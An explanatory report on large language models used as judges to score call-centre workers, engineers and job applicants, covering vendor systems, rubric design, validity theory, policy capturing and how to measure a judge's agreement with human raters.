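# Aligning AI systems that evaluate human workers with what their employers intend

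## How AI systems came to score human work

An AI judge is a large language model that scores, grades or ranks a person's work or application against stated criteria. Call centres use AI judges to mark customer calls, software companies use them to assess engineers' code, and recruiters use them to sort job applications. The scores can affect pay, promotion, layoffs and hiring, so it matters whether high scores go to the work the employer wants.

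A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Further training makes it good at following written instructions, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models of this kind. The text given to the model is called the prompt. For an AI judge, the prompt contains the work itself, such as a call transcript, and questions from a rubric, the employer's written list of scoring criteria and their weights. Nobody has to program a separate rule for each criterion, because a manager can type in a question, such as whether the worker checked the caller's identity, and the model will return an answer.

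Call centres adopted AI scoring early because they already had recordings and scoring forms. In traditional quality assurance, trained evaluators listen to a few calls per worker and fill in the form by hand. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, who work at Observe.AI, a company that builds AI scoring systems, write in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) that humans typically review under 5% of calls. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells call-centre software called Amazon Connect. Its *Amazon Connect now provides metrics on completion of agent performance evaluations* (2025) gives five evaluations per worker per month as an example of a company's internal policy, and adds that regulators and union agreements can also require a set number. For someone who takes 400 calls a month, five is a little over 1%, and one bad call makes up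 a fifth of the record. Evaluators also differ from one another. The case for automated quality assurance (Auto-QA), in which software scores customer calls or chats in place of human listeners, starts from these small samples and differences between evaluators.

Software filled in some of these forms before language models did. Genesys, another supplier, still offers an older technique in which an administrator lists phrases such as "I want to cancel", and the program enters an answer when it finds one of them in the call (*Automated scoring options in evaluation forms*). In March 2024 AWS began to let managers evaluate up to 100% of customer interactions automatically, mainly for things like script adherence and the handling of sensitive data (AWS, 2024). That December it began to let them write their criteria in ordinary language and have a language model complete and submit the evaluation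 (*Amazon Connect Contact Lens now automates agent performance evaluations using generative AI*, 2024). At about the same time, Ingle, Sachdeva and colleagues compared eight language models on this work and found that the larger ones did better (*Probing the Depths of Language Models’ Contact-Center Knowledge for Quality Assurance*).

### One call, step by step

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues print parts of a sample call that makes a good test case. The worker, Monica, greets the customer and asks for a name, then for a phone number and the last four digits of a debit card. The customer has sent a payment, apparently to a scammer, and wants it back. Monica explains that the company cannot cancel a completed payment, but the customer can send the recipient a request for its return.

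Speech recognition first turns the recording into text. Observe.AI's system has a word error rate of 11.2%, or about eleven wrong, missing or extra words for every hundred spoken. The average call in the company's study lasted about 20 minutes, which at that rate means roughly two hundred errors. One of Monica's lines was transcribed as "okay and the person was on his scam". The transcript also loses the sound of the voices, although some of the rubric questions Observe.AI's customers use are about tone.

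Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used 30 questions from real call-centre rubrics and classed 20 as subjective (did the worker listen actively?) and 10 as objective (did the worker resolve the issue?). Each question has sub-criteria that define what counts. For issue resolution, the worker must provide a resolution or a full clarification by the end of the call, and the customer must acknowledge it, though an "okay" is enough. Monica could meet both criteria even if the customer has still lost money, whereas a stricter reader would mark the issue unresolved.

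The suppliers know that the wording of questions matters. Genesys builds the prompt automatically from the text of the form, including the help text beside each question, and advises customers to replace vague questions with observable ones. For example, it suggests asking whether the worker let the customer finish speaking without interruption, instead of whether the worker showed patience. AWS's *Evaluate performance using generative AI (preview)* recommends against highly subjective questions, such as whether the worker was attentive, and against any question that needs information from outside the transcript. The drawback of excluding outside information is that the form can't ask whether the scammer ever returned the money.

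Observe.AI gives the judge model the question and transcript and prompts it to list evidence for each sub-criterion, combine the evidence into a rationale, give a confidence figure between 0 and 100, and only then state the final answer, in this case Yes or No. The model generates the confidence figure as part of its text. The figure isn't calculated from how often the model has been right on similar calls, so a confidence of 90 need not mean that nine in ten such answers are correct.

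Some suppliers filter answers by confidence. Genesys withholds low-confidence answers and also tracks "rolling accuracy", which depends on how often people have edited the AI's answer to a given question. This measure works only if people keep reviewing the answers. In *Automated completion of AI-answered agent evaluations* (2025), Genesys announced a form type that the system submits automatically once software or preset defaults have answered every question. Previously, a person had to submit the form. If supervisors stop opening the forms, they will also stop correcting them, and the AI's answers to a question could then look accurate because nobody had checked them.

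The answers are then combined into a total score. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now supports points-based scoring in performance evaluations* (2026) gives an example in which solving the customer's problem earns 40 points, following the compliance rules earns 20 and greeting the customer properly earns 10. Under the older AWS method, managers give each question a percentage weight, and the weights must sum to 100. If Monica passes on everything, she gets 70 points. If the judge decides that she did not solve the customer's problem but passes her on the rest, she gets 30. More than half of the available points therefore depend on the one answer that two careful readers could dispute. NiCE's *Form Manager*, the guide to another supplier's form-building tool, describes a stricter option in which an employer marks a question as critical, so that a wrong answer to it fails the whole evaluation.

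A coaching note usually follows. Observe.AI's researchers prompt the model separately for the worker's strengths and for areas to improve, with a score from 0 to 100 for each. Typical advice in their examples is to rely less on scripted phrases or to explain the next steps more clearly. NiCE summarizes the top three areas of a worker's performance, based on the score weightings where the form has them. The weights therefore influence both Monica's total and what her manager talks to her about.

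Mayilvaghanan and colleagues write that these scores directly influence pay, promotion and career advancement, though they give no figures for how often or how much. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers at Ogletree Deakins, says in Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025) that performance evaluations feed into decisions about promotions, compensation, bonuses and workforce reductions. She adds that a flaw in the evaluation carries through to each of those decisions.

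The biggest change from human scoring is the volume. Genesys allows up to 50 AI-scored evaluations per worker per day, compared with five a month in AWS's example of a company policy. Scoring more calls per worker makes the average less dependent on luck, but it doesn't reduce an error that the AI judge makes in the same way on every call. A single lenient or harsh interpretation of "resolved" now applies to every worker.

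### Code, sales and job applications

The same pattern applies to other work that leaves a text record. Engineers save their changes to a program as commits and group them into pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes go into the product. A judge's prompt can consist of the change, the reviewers' comments and a rubric on code quality. In hiring, the application replaces the transcript, and the job description often serves as the rubric. A recorded interview can go through nearly the same steps as Monica's call.

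One early product covered several of these jobs at once. In October 2024 Rippling, which sells software to personnel departments, introduced Talent Signal. According to Josh Bersin's *Can AI Do Performance Reviews?*, it takes in work from GitHub (where engineers keep their code), from Salesforce and Gong (sales records and sales calls) and from Zendesk (customer support). Apart from the work, the system gets only the employee's job level, with no data on age, gender or tenure. It looks at the last 90 days, and it

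- measures output, such as lines of code, peer reviews, closed deals or closed cases, and compares it with a broad rubric that Rippling developed from client data;
- looks for habits of language or code quality among the high performers and applies them as standards to everyone else;
- applies the employer's own rubric of company values, such as collaboration or innovation.

The manager receives a rating (high-performing, on-track or needs attention), a ranking of team members in the same function and at the same level, and written feedback with reasons. The manager decides whether the employee sees the feedback.

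A system that learns its standards from high performers differs from the call-centre form because nobody writes the criteria down in advance. If the best salespeople ask a lot of questions, the system marks other salespeople on how many questions they ask. This could pick up something useful that no manager had put into words, or an irrelevant habit that the top sellers happen to share. Any mistake in how the system chose the top sellers also carries over into the scores.

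Bersin, a personnel industry analyst who appeared on stage with Rippling's chief operating officer at the launch, was very positive about the product and argued, without offering measurements, that it is less biased than managers. He also noted that Meta and Atlassian already used software to grade engineers on code quality, and that Eightfold, Workday's HiredScore and most vendors of applicant-tracking software already scored candidates against job descriptions. He did not say which of these systems used language models, and this sort of scoring predates them.

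The bank JPMorgan Chase allows a more limited use of AI. In November 2025, Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) reported that the bank would let managers use AI to help write performance reviews. According to Carrier Management (2025), the bank's guidelines let managers use an internal chatbot to write the text but warn that the technology is "not a substitute for human judgment". The guidelines also bar managers from using AI to assign performance scores or decide pay or promotions.

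The rule is probably harder to follow than to state. A manager who picks a number after reading a fluent draft full of criticisms has not picked it independently. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Bloomberg Government that the risk arises when managers use a tool to make the judgment for them, not just to gather information and speed up the review. He also thought that companies paying for such tools are probably buying them to replace some of the time managers spend.

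### How common this is

No official survey counts AI judges separately. The closest figures cover algorithmic management, the broader category of software that does some of a manager's work. Much of that software contains no language model.

The newest figures come from Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions. Its report *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, published in October 2026, found that 19% of EU employees say a computer program monitors their performance. Algorithmic management was most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport. However, the interviews date from 2024, and AWS released its generative scoring only in December of that year. The 19% is better read as the share of employees whose performance was already monitored by software when AI judges arrived.

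Managers report much higher numbers, at least in the United States. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them and asked whether their firms had tools to set targets, reward good performance, sanction poor performance or keep a leaderboard. On average, 90% of American managers reported at least one such tool, against 35% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, tools that reward (23%) were more common than tools that sanction (14%). These results are compatible with Eurofound's because a firm can own a tool that affects only some of its staff, the OECD's definition is very broad, and workers do not always know what software their employer runs. Among managers who use algorithmic management, 27% reported trouble following the logic of its decisions or recommendations.

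A third survey, by the European Commission, covered all 27 EU states in 2024 and 2025. In *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of EU workers use AI for work, and that algorithmic management, including automated performance evaluation, is less common than digital monitoring but still significant. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reports that algorithmic management affects about a quarter of the more than 70,000 workers surveyed.

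The only evidence on AI use in written reviews comes from commercial polls. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, from October 2026, cites a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway in which 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar poll a year earlier had found 41%, but the two were worded differently, so they cannot establish a decline. Neither poll distinguishes using AI to help write a review from using it to help judge the worker.

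### Judging a person and judging a model

Much of the research on AI judges concerns the grading of other AI systems, and call centres now use the same tools to grade both AI agents and human workers. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now uses generative AI to automatically evaluate self-service interactions* (2026) reports that evaluation forms now also cover calls handled by an AI agent, with questions such as whether the agent resolved all of the customer's issues. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026), from the call-centre software company Dialpad, tests models both on yes-or-no questions about customer calls and on rating an AI agent's work. Some of the models are decision models, a newer type that returns one of a fixed set of answers with a probability for each. Decision models can be much cheaper to run, but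 they produce no written rationale. That matters more when they score a worker, who may want to know why she lost 40 points, than when they monitor software.

When an AI judge misgrades a model's output, the developer has a bad measurement and can rerun the test or discard the result. A worker who is misgraded, however, learns of the grade. AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now enables you to capture agent acknowledgements* (2025) describes a process in which workers receive a notice to review their evaluation, acknowledge that they have done so, and can add a note.

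People also act on what they learn about how they are scored. One of Genesys's sample criteria is that the worker uses the customer's name within the first 30 seconds, and anyone who knows that will start doing it, whether or not customers care. Training a model against a judge's scores can produce a similar shift, but developers choose when to do that, while workers adjust on their own from the first week the scores have consequences.

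In the EU, data protection law sets safeguards for automated decisions about workers, and the AI Act classes certain systems for managing workers as high-risk. Workers' rights under these laws are of little use without a practical way to object. AWS's example of a worker's response is a note that reads "reviewed and accepted feedback on being more empathetic towards angry customers".

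## What it means for a score to match the employer's intent

Monica's call could earn 70 points or only 30, depending on whether the AI judge decides that she solved the customer's problem. The right score depends on what the company wanted from the call. She failed if it wanted the customer to get the money back, though no colleague could have done better, but she did well if it wanted the customer to leave knowing what could still be done.

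A score matches the employer's intent when higher scores go to work that better serves the employer's goal. The goal is what the employer wants from the work itself, such as solved problems, reliable code or hires who do well. A transcript rarely shows directly whether the work met the goal, so somebody chooses criteria to stand for it and writes them down as a rubric, usually with weights. The model then reads the rubric and applies it to the work. A fault in the goal, the criteria, the rubric or the model's application of it can prevent the score from matching the intent.

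| Link that fails | Calls | Code | Hiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer's goal | The company wants short calls and solved problems but has never settled which matters more | The company wants features quickly and wants few defects, with no agreed trade-off | The sales director wants posts filled fast, and the personnel department wants people who stay |
| Criteria | A polite tone stands for a solved problem | Lines written stand for a working product | Years of experience stand for skill |
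| Rubric | The form has no question on whether the worker's advice was correct | The form covers style and leaves out security | The job description demands a degree that the manager would happily waive |
| Model's reading | The model takes a customer's weary "okay" as agreement that the problem is solved | The model marks a short, clear function as incomplete | The model treats a low asking price as a sign of inexperience |

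*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), by Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, uses a similar sequence of steps, taken from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. It starts with a broad concept, then moves to a precise definition, a scoring procedure and finally the scores. The paper applies this sequence to AI judges that grade text written by other software. Most experiments on rubrics, and on how models interpret them, use that kind of grading.

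A judge can't apply a criterion that is missing from its rubric, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out in a study of rubrics for legal work. Even a complete rubric may not settle which of two pieces of work is better, because the criteria can conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports an experiment on how AI judges handle such conflicts. Each item met or failed each of five criteria, and a judge could prefer one item only if it did better on some criterion and worse on none. If each item did better on something, the judge had to decline to choose. The rules forbade weighting the criteria or counting how many each item met. In 577 cases, a judge picked a winner that the rules didn't support and picked it again when the order changed. The winner was always the item that met more criteria. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not have known that the judge was applying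 a forbidden rule.

Explicit weights, like those on the AWS scale, close this gap. Developers of judges that compare chatbots' answers often don't set explicit weights. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), the usual score for K criteria is w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Kv_K, where each v is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not, and every weight w is 1/K. A call-centre form scored this way would give the greeting as much weight as the solution.

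The model can misread even a good rubric. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which language models replaced the definitions in the prompt with their own and mixed up separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria it scores at the same time, even though the work hasn't changed. If this also happens in call scoring, adding a question about greetings could change the answer on whether Monica solved the problem.

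Human raters also know things that nobody wrote down. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges came closest to human raters where the rubric described something visible in the text. They fell short where a level's meaning seemed to depend on background knowledge, such as what essays by language learners are usually like. The cause may be literal reading, habits from training or a tendency to avoid top marks, but the data could not separate these causes. Call-centre prompts leave similar gaps. To score a worker's strengths, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues use a prompt that gives empathy, clarity, ownership and patience as examples but describes only scores of 0 and 100, so the model has to work out what deserves a 60.

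### Validity and the criterion problem

Psychologists have long studied how well a test score reflects the quality its users want to measure, which they call validity. The simplest check compares the score with a trusted outside measure, called a criterion (a different use of the word from the criteria in a rubric). *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who tests applicants with blocks but cares only whether the test predicts something useful.

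This check needs an outside measure that people accept, and there may be none for qualities such as empathy. For those cases Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea of construct validity. The researcher works out what else should be true if the score measures the quality, then looks for evidence on each point. In their illustration, scores on a test of proneness to anxiety correlate at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by students' fraternity brothers (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The scores have almost no correlation with the students' career aims, which counts against the idea that the test measures ambition. By the same logic, an empathy score should be higher on calls where an angry customer calms down, and it should not depend on whether the worker has a regional accent.

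Cronbach and Meehl also warned that the outside measure used to check a test may be no better than the test. They describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because he straightened a desk blotter. A manager's opinion of a worker can rest on equally little evidence. Over time, a new measure can replace the judgement that first supported it. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, and they now trust the thermometer over their hands. An AI judge that disagrees with managers is therefore not automatically wrong. But people had other evidence for trusting thermometers, such as consistent readings at melting points, and they would need comparable evidence to trust an AI judge.

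Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. A call score could be a valid record of whether Monica followed the script but a poor basis for making her a team leader.

Personnel psychologists call the difficulty of finding a good measure of job performance the criterion problem. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes two ways a measure can fail. A deficient measure leaves out an important part of the job, and a contaminated measure includes something that isn't part of it. The council's example is the training grades of American military recruits, which came largely from written tests. The grades could therefore leave out the handling of equipment (deficiency) and reward verbal ability more than the job did (contamination).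 Objective measures such as sales volume have these faults too. Linda Gottfredson notes in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (1991) that critics called sales volume a partial measure of performance that also reflects working conditions outside the worker's control.

She separates two questions that a single validity figure can hide: what the measure captures, and whether that serves the organisation's goals. For example, an AI judge could measure politeness extremely well for a company whose customers mainly want correct answers.

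### Broken scripts and deleted code

Suppose a worker solves a customer's problem but departs from the script, skipping the greeting and a compliance step. On the AWS scale she gets 40 points, while a colleague who follows every step but doesn't solve the problem gets 30. If the employer marks the compliance question as critical in NiCE's software, the worker who solved the problem fails the whole evaluation.

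Either result could match the employer's intent. The company has good reason to fail her if she skipped an identity check, because she might have given a stranger access to an account. But if she skipped a scripted apology that no customer would miss, the points for it are contamination. The script doesn't show which parts are there for safety and which from habit, so somebody has to specify that in the rubric.

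The format of a question can make it harder for a score to match the employer's intent. In the template Laskar and colleagues print for human agents, the question is whether the agent carried out a given step, and the only possible answers are yes and no. A worker who had a good reason to skip the step gets the same "no" as one who forgot. In their template for AI agents, the question is whether the agent completed the customer's task, and the possible answers include "appropriately transferred" and "appropriately out of scope". Employers could allow similar answers when scoring human workers.

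Suppose an engineer replaces 2,000 lines of tangled code with 200 clear ones. Rippling's Talent Signal includes lines of code among its measures of output. Used alone, that count would be deficient, because it gives no credit for making a program easier to maintain, and contaminated, because it rewards wordiness. Changing the criterion to "leaves the code simpler" helps, but the deleted lines may have handled a payment failure that happens twice a year. A judge that reads only the change can't detect this, however good its rubric, although later defects might reveal it.

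### Recovering the weights managers really use

Some employers reward behaviour that differs from their stated values. A company may list collaboration as its top value and then promote whoever closes the most deals. Talent Signal both applies the employer's stated values and learns habits from high performers. At such a company, the two methods would favour different people.

Policy capturing is a way of finding out what managers actually reward. A researcher shows a manager cases that vary on known criteria, and the manager gives each an overall rating. Regression, a statistical method that fits a formula to data, then estimates how much each criterion affected the rating. In the invented example below, a manager rates eight calls from 0 to 100. The last column gives the points each call would get on the AWS scale.

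| Problem solved | Rules followed | Proper greeting | Manager's rating | Official points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 95 | 70 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 75 | 60 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 45 | 50 |
| Yes | No | No | 45 | 40 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 65 | 30 |
| No | Yes | No | 65 | 20 |
| No | No | Yes | 35 | 10 |
| No | No | No | 15 | 0 |

The calls cover every combination once, so the weights are differences between averages. The four calls that followed the rules average 75 and the four that didn't average 35, so following the rules is worth 40 points to this manager. Solving the problem is worth 20 (65 against 45) and the greeting 10 (60 against 50). The fitted formula is:

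rating = 20 + 20 × solved + 40 × rules + 10 × greeting

A scale that gives 20 points for solving the problem and 40 for following the rules misses each of this manager's ratings by 5 points and accounts for about 95% of their variation. The official scale reverses those weights. It gives 50 to a polite worker who solves the problem but breaks a rule, and 30 to a polite worker who follows the rules but doesn't solve the problem. The manager rates them 45 and 65. An AI judge that follows the rubric will therefore look wrong to this manager, and one that imitates the manager will break the company's policy.

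Rotundo and Sackett, in *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance* (2002), asked 504 managers in 15 North American organisations to rate 34 short profiles each. The profiles varied in how well people did their core tasks, how much they helped the organisation's social life (which psychologists call citizenship) and how much harm they did. One profile describes Rob, a cashier who rarely makes errors with change, always attends events that promote the store's well-being and never gossips about other cashiers. On average, managers gave core tasks a weight of 0.50, citizenship 0.29 and harmful behaviour −0.52, where the weight is how many standard deviations the rating moves when the behaviour changes by one standard deviation.

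Individual managers differed widely from the averages, with the weight on core tasks ranging from 0.02 to 0.79. They fell roughly into three groups: some put core tasks first, some put avoiding harm first, and most weighted the two about equally. The organisation a manager worked for did not explain the differences. This is a problem for any employer that hopes to find its intent by studying its managers, because they may have no common policy. Rotundo and Sackett suggest that strong personal policies could have hidden differences between organisations, and that training might change the result.

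The same method works on a language model. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, paired 10,800 invented software developer profiles with each of 16 project descriptions. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate each of the 172,800 pairs on a 10-point scale of hiring probability. A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in the scores. Having less experience than the project required lowered the score by 2.25 points, having no record on the platform by 1.2, and having quite different technical skills by 0.7.

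The model also deducted points when workers asked for less money than the client had offered. In one explanation, it wrote that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". Some recruiters might agree, but a client on a tight budget might welcome a low rate. Nobody had told the model to treat one as a fault. The researchers propose showing human recruiters the same profiles and promising them real recommendations based on their answers, to give them a reason to answer honestly. Without that comparison, the weights show what the model rewards but not whether recruiters value the same things.

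Policy capturing recovers weights only for criteria that the researcher has included, so a manager's dislike of certain accents will not appear if no profile mentions an accent. The results also depend on the mix of cases. When Rotundo and Sackett reweighted their data to make serious misconduct rare, as it is in most workplaces, the weight on harmful behaviour fell and the weight on core tasks rose. In ordinary personnel records, the criteria tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which one the manager is responding to. A recovered weight also doesn't explain why the manager cares about a criterion. The manager in the example may care about rules because a regulator recently fined the company, or may just like tidy calls.

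### Whose intent counts

People who deal with the same worker often want different things from her. A customer who calls to cancel a subscription wants it cancelled. The executives may want to keep the customer, and the team's manager may want the call over in six minutes. If the rubric gives points for offering a discount before cancelling, a call that infuriated the customer can score highly. Departments' interests can conflict too. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, notes that a tool for predicting performance may improve outcomes in one area of an organisation and harm another.

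Differences between groups of raters may be smaller than this suggests. *The relative importance of task, citizenship and counterproductive performance* (Lievens, Conway and De Corte, 2008) reports a policy-capturing study of 612 nurses, personnel recruiters and sales representatives in Belgium, some of them supervisors. Core tasks accounted for 39% of the explained variation in supervisors' ratings and 36% in colleagues' ratings, while citizenship accounted for 31% and 34%. Describing the organisation as strongly team-based also moved the figures by about three percentage points. The type of job mattered far more, with core tasks accounting for 44% among nurses and 24% among recruiters. Using one rubric for every job may therefore misrepresent raters' views more than letting supervisors write the rubric without asking colleagues. The study did not include customers or executives, whose interests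 probably differ more.

There is a good case for treating the official rubric as the employer's intent, because workers can read it, plan around it and hold the company to it. But the people who write rubrics may put down what sounds respectable, while managers know from experience what makes the work succeed. Neither source deserves automatic trust, so when they disagree, it is sensible to show both the rubric's weights and the managers' weights to someone with the authority to choose, and to record the choice. Gottfredson similarly argues that choosing a measure of performance is ultimately a judgement about how much the organisation values different kinds of performance.

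If nobody specifies what a criterion means, the score depends on the model's interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a "strong" job application, a phrase that reasonable people interpret differently. The model has to apply one meaning to produce a score, and the score then looks as if it followed directly from the rubric. Human evaluators also have to interpret the wording, but when two of them disagree, the employer has a chance to notice that the wording was unclear.

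The hardest case is an unfair employer. Suppose a company's managers give lower ratings to salespeople with foreign accents, regardless of how much they sell, and an AI judge learns to copy those ratings perfectly. One view is that the judge is aligned because it does what the people in charge do, and that the managers are to blame. On this view, calling the judge misaligned would wrongly suggest that a better model could solve the problem.

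Messick distinguishes harm from a faulty measurement, which is a problem for test designers, from harm that follows from an accurate one, which is a problem of social policy. If the company's goal is sales, the accent penalty is contamination, and the judge fails both the company and the worker even though it agrees with every manager. If the owner does want to hold back people with accents, the judge matches the employer's intent, but that intent is wrong.

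Some people would not call a judge aligned in any sense if it matches an employer's unfair intent. Messick gives them some support, because he counted fairness and the social consequences of using a score as part of validity. Hoffmann and colleagues leave open whether hiring models should follow human preferences at all, since doing so could reproduce human bias. Defining alignment as matching the employer's intent is still more useful for checking a judge, because it separates the accuracy of the score from the fairness of the goal. But showing that a judge matches the employer's intent does not show that the intent is fair.

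## Why agreement with human raters is not enough

Employers and suppliers usually check an AI judge by running it on a few hundred calls, code changes or applications that human raters have already scored, then counting how often the verdicts match. Researchers call the human verdicts "labels" and often call the match rate "accuracy", as if the labels were the truth.

Checking an AI judge's agreement with human raters takes little effort and exposes a judge that has badly misread the rubric. But the result depends heavily on how the employer measures agreement and how good the raters' labels are.

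### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. It can be high just because one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a human evaluator passes 950 of 1,000 calls and fails 50. The judge also passes 950, and the two agree on 920 calls, or 92%. Both passed the same number, so the 80 disagreements split evenly between 40 calls that only the judge failed and 40 that only the human failed. The judge therefore catches only 10 of the 50 failures, and the human would have passed four out of five of the calls it fails.

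Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If the judge and the human each passed 95% of calls at random, they would both pass 90.25% of them and both fail 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. Kappa measures how far the judge gets from that level towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

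A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The table compares Judge A with two other invented judges on the same calls.

| Judge | Calls passed | Failures caught, out of 50 | Calls failed that the human passed | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 950 | 10 | 40 | 92% | 0.16 |
| B (stricter) | 890 | 40 | 70 | 92% | 0.46 |
| C (passes every call) | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

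Judge C is useless even though it has the highest raw agreement. Judge B has the same raw agreement as Judge A and catches four times as many failures, but it also fails 30 more calls that the human passed. An employer worried about identity checks might accept those extra failed calls, while a worker whose bonus depends on the score probably wouldn't.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend publishing the four underlying counts (both pass, both fail, and the two kinds of disagreement) alongside any single figure. They also show that five popular statistics, including the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, are identical when every verdict is pass or fail, so a supplier that reports all three correlations for such verdicts has reported the same number three times. Kappa adds information because it falls below the others when the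 judge's pass rate differs from the human's.

Some researchers avoid kappa when one verdict dominates, because it can be very low even when raters nearly always agree. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and uses raw agreement and two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For Judge A, PABAK would be 0.84 and AC1 would be 0.91, against a kappa of 0.16. All three are calculated from the same four counts, and a reader needs those counts to see that the judge missed 40 of the 50 failures.

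A single agreement score for a whole form can also hide a failure on one criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of an easy criterion that applies to 80% of items, with a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that applies to 5%, with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the answers gives about 0.85, whereas averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. On a call-centre form, the easy criterion could be whether the worker greeted the caller, and the hard one whether the worker committed a rare but serious breach of the rules.

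If a judge can answer "cannot assess", its measured agreement with human raters also depends on whether evaluators drop those items, count them as fails or treat them as a third verdict. A kappa of 0.7 from a judge that declined to assess 40% of the items isn't comparable with 0.7 from one that declined 5%.

Results from one test may not carry over to another, so employers still need to test an AI judge on their own form. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a standard test in which people and judges pick the better of two chatbot answers. A judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Agreement of 85% on an evenly split two-way choice would give a kappa of 0.70, so part of the gap is probably because the raw figures leave out pairs that people called a tie. The judges' ranking also changed with the test. Llama 3.3 70B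 came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers.

### Right order, wrong pass mark

When the judge gives a score on a scale, researchers often use rank correlation to measure its agreement with human raters. Spearman's version ranks the items from best to worst according to each rater and measures how closely the two orders match, regardless of how high the scores are. It runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

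Lyu and Thompson (2026) illustrate this problem in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*. A worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is perfect, but a summary needs at least a 7 to be acceptable, so the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none. The two differ in severity, which is how harsh or lenient a rater is on average.

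Lyu and Thompson compared 4,501 human ratings of AI-written responses to workplace tasks with the scores of 33 AI judge set-ups, which combined different models, prompts and training. The human raters were workers with experience in the relevant occupations, and they used a nine-point scale. Twenty-five of the set-ups put at least 60% of pairs of responses in the same order as the workers did (guessing would give 50%). But the share of responses that the judges found acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Most set-ups were harsher than the workers, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave scores that were 3.23 points lower on average.

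A judge's severity matters a great deal if everyone who scores above 80 points gets a bonus, but it matters little if an employer only wants to find the ten best applicants and one judge scores them all. Employers can correct for severity by shifting the scores to match a sample of human ratings, which removed most of the average error in this study. But the corrected scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variation may come from disagreement among the workers.

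Even the agreement on order was fairly shallow. The best judge ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, while a simple statistical model trained on 36,649 ratings ordered 64.3% correctly by looking only at which words a response contained.

### Customer calls

The most direct recent evidence on call scoring comes from Dialpad, where Laskar and colleagues compared 13 large language models with nine decision models in November 2026. With no training or worked examples for the task, the 22 models answered 1,036 yes-or-no questions about service quality on 187 real calls, one to ten per call. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-27B, matched the stored label on 88.1% of questions. The best decision model, Clef, matched it on 87.5%, and the weakest of the 22 matched it on 73.0%.

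The models did about equally well on a related task, judging whether the worker had carried out a particular step, such as verifying the caller's identity. The best accuracy on 2,938 such questions from 263 calls was 87.5%.

An uneven mix of "yes" and "no" answers does not seem to explain the best quality-assurance result. Qwen also scored 88.1 on macro-F1, which gives the two answers equal weight however often each occurs. On the questions about procedural steps, however, its accuracy was 87.2% and its macro-F1 was only 81.3, which suggests that it did worse on the rarer answer.

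The ranking of the leading models is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that answers about the same piece of work are not independent, because one misreading can affect several of them. For a result of 88%, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points if all 1,036 answers were independent, and nearly 5 if the answers on each call were either all right or all wrong. Many of the models fall within that range.

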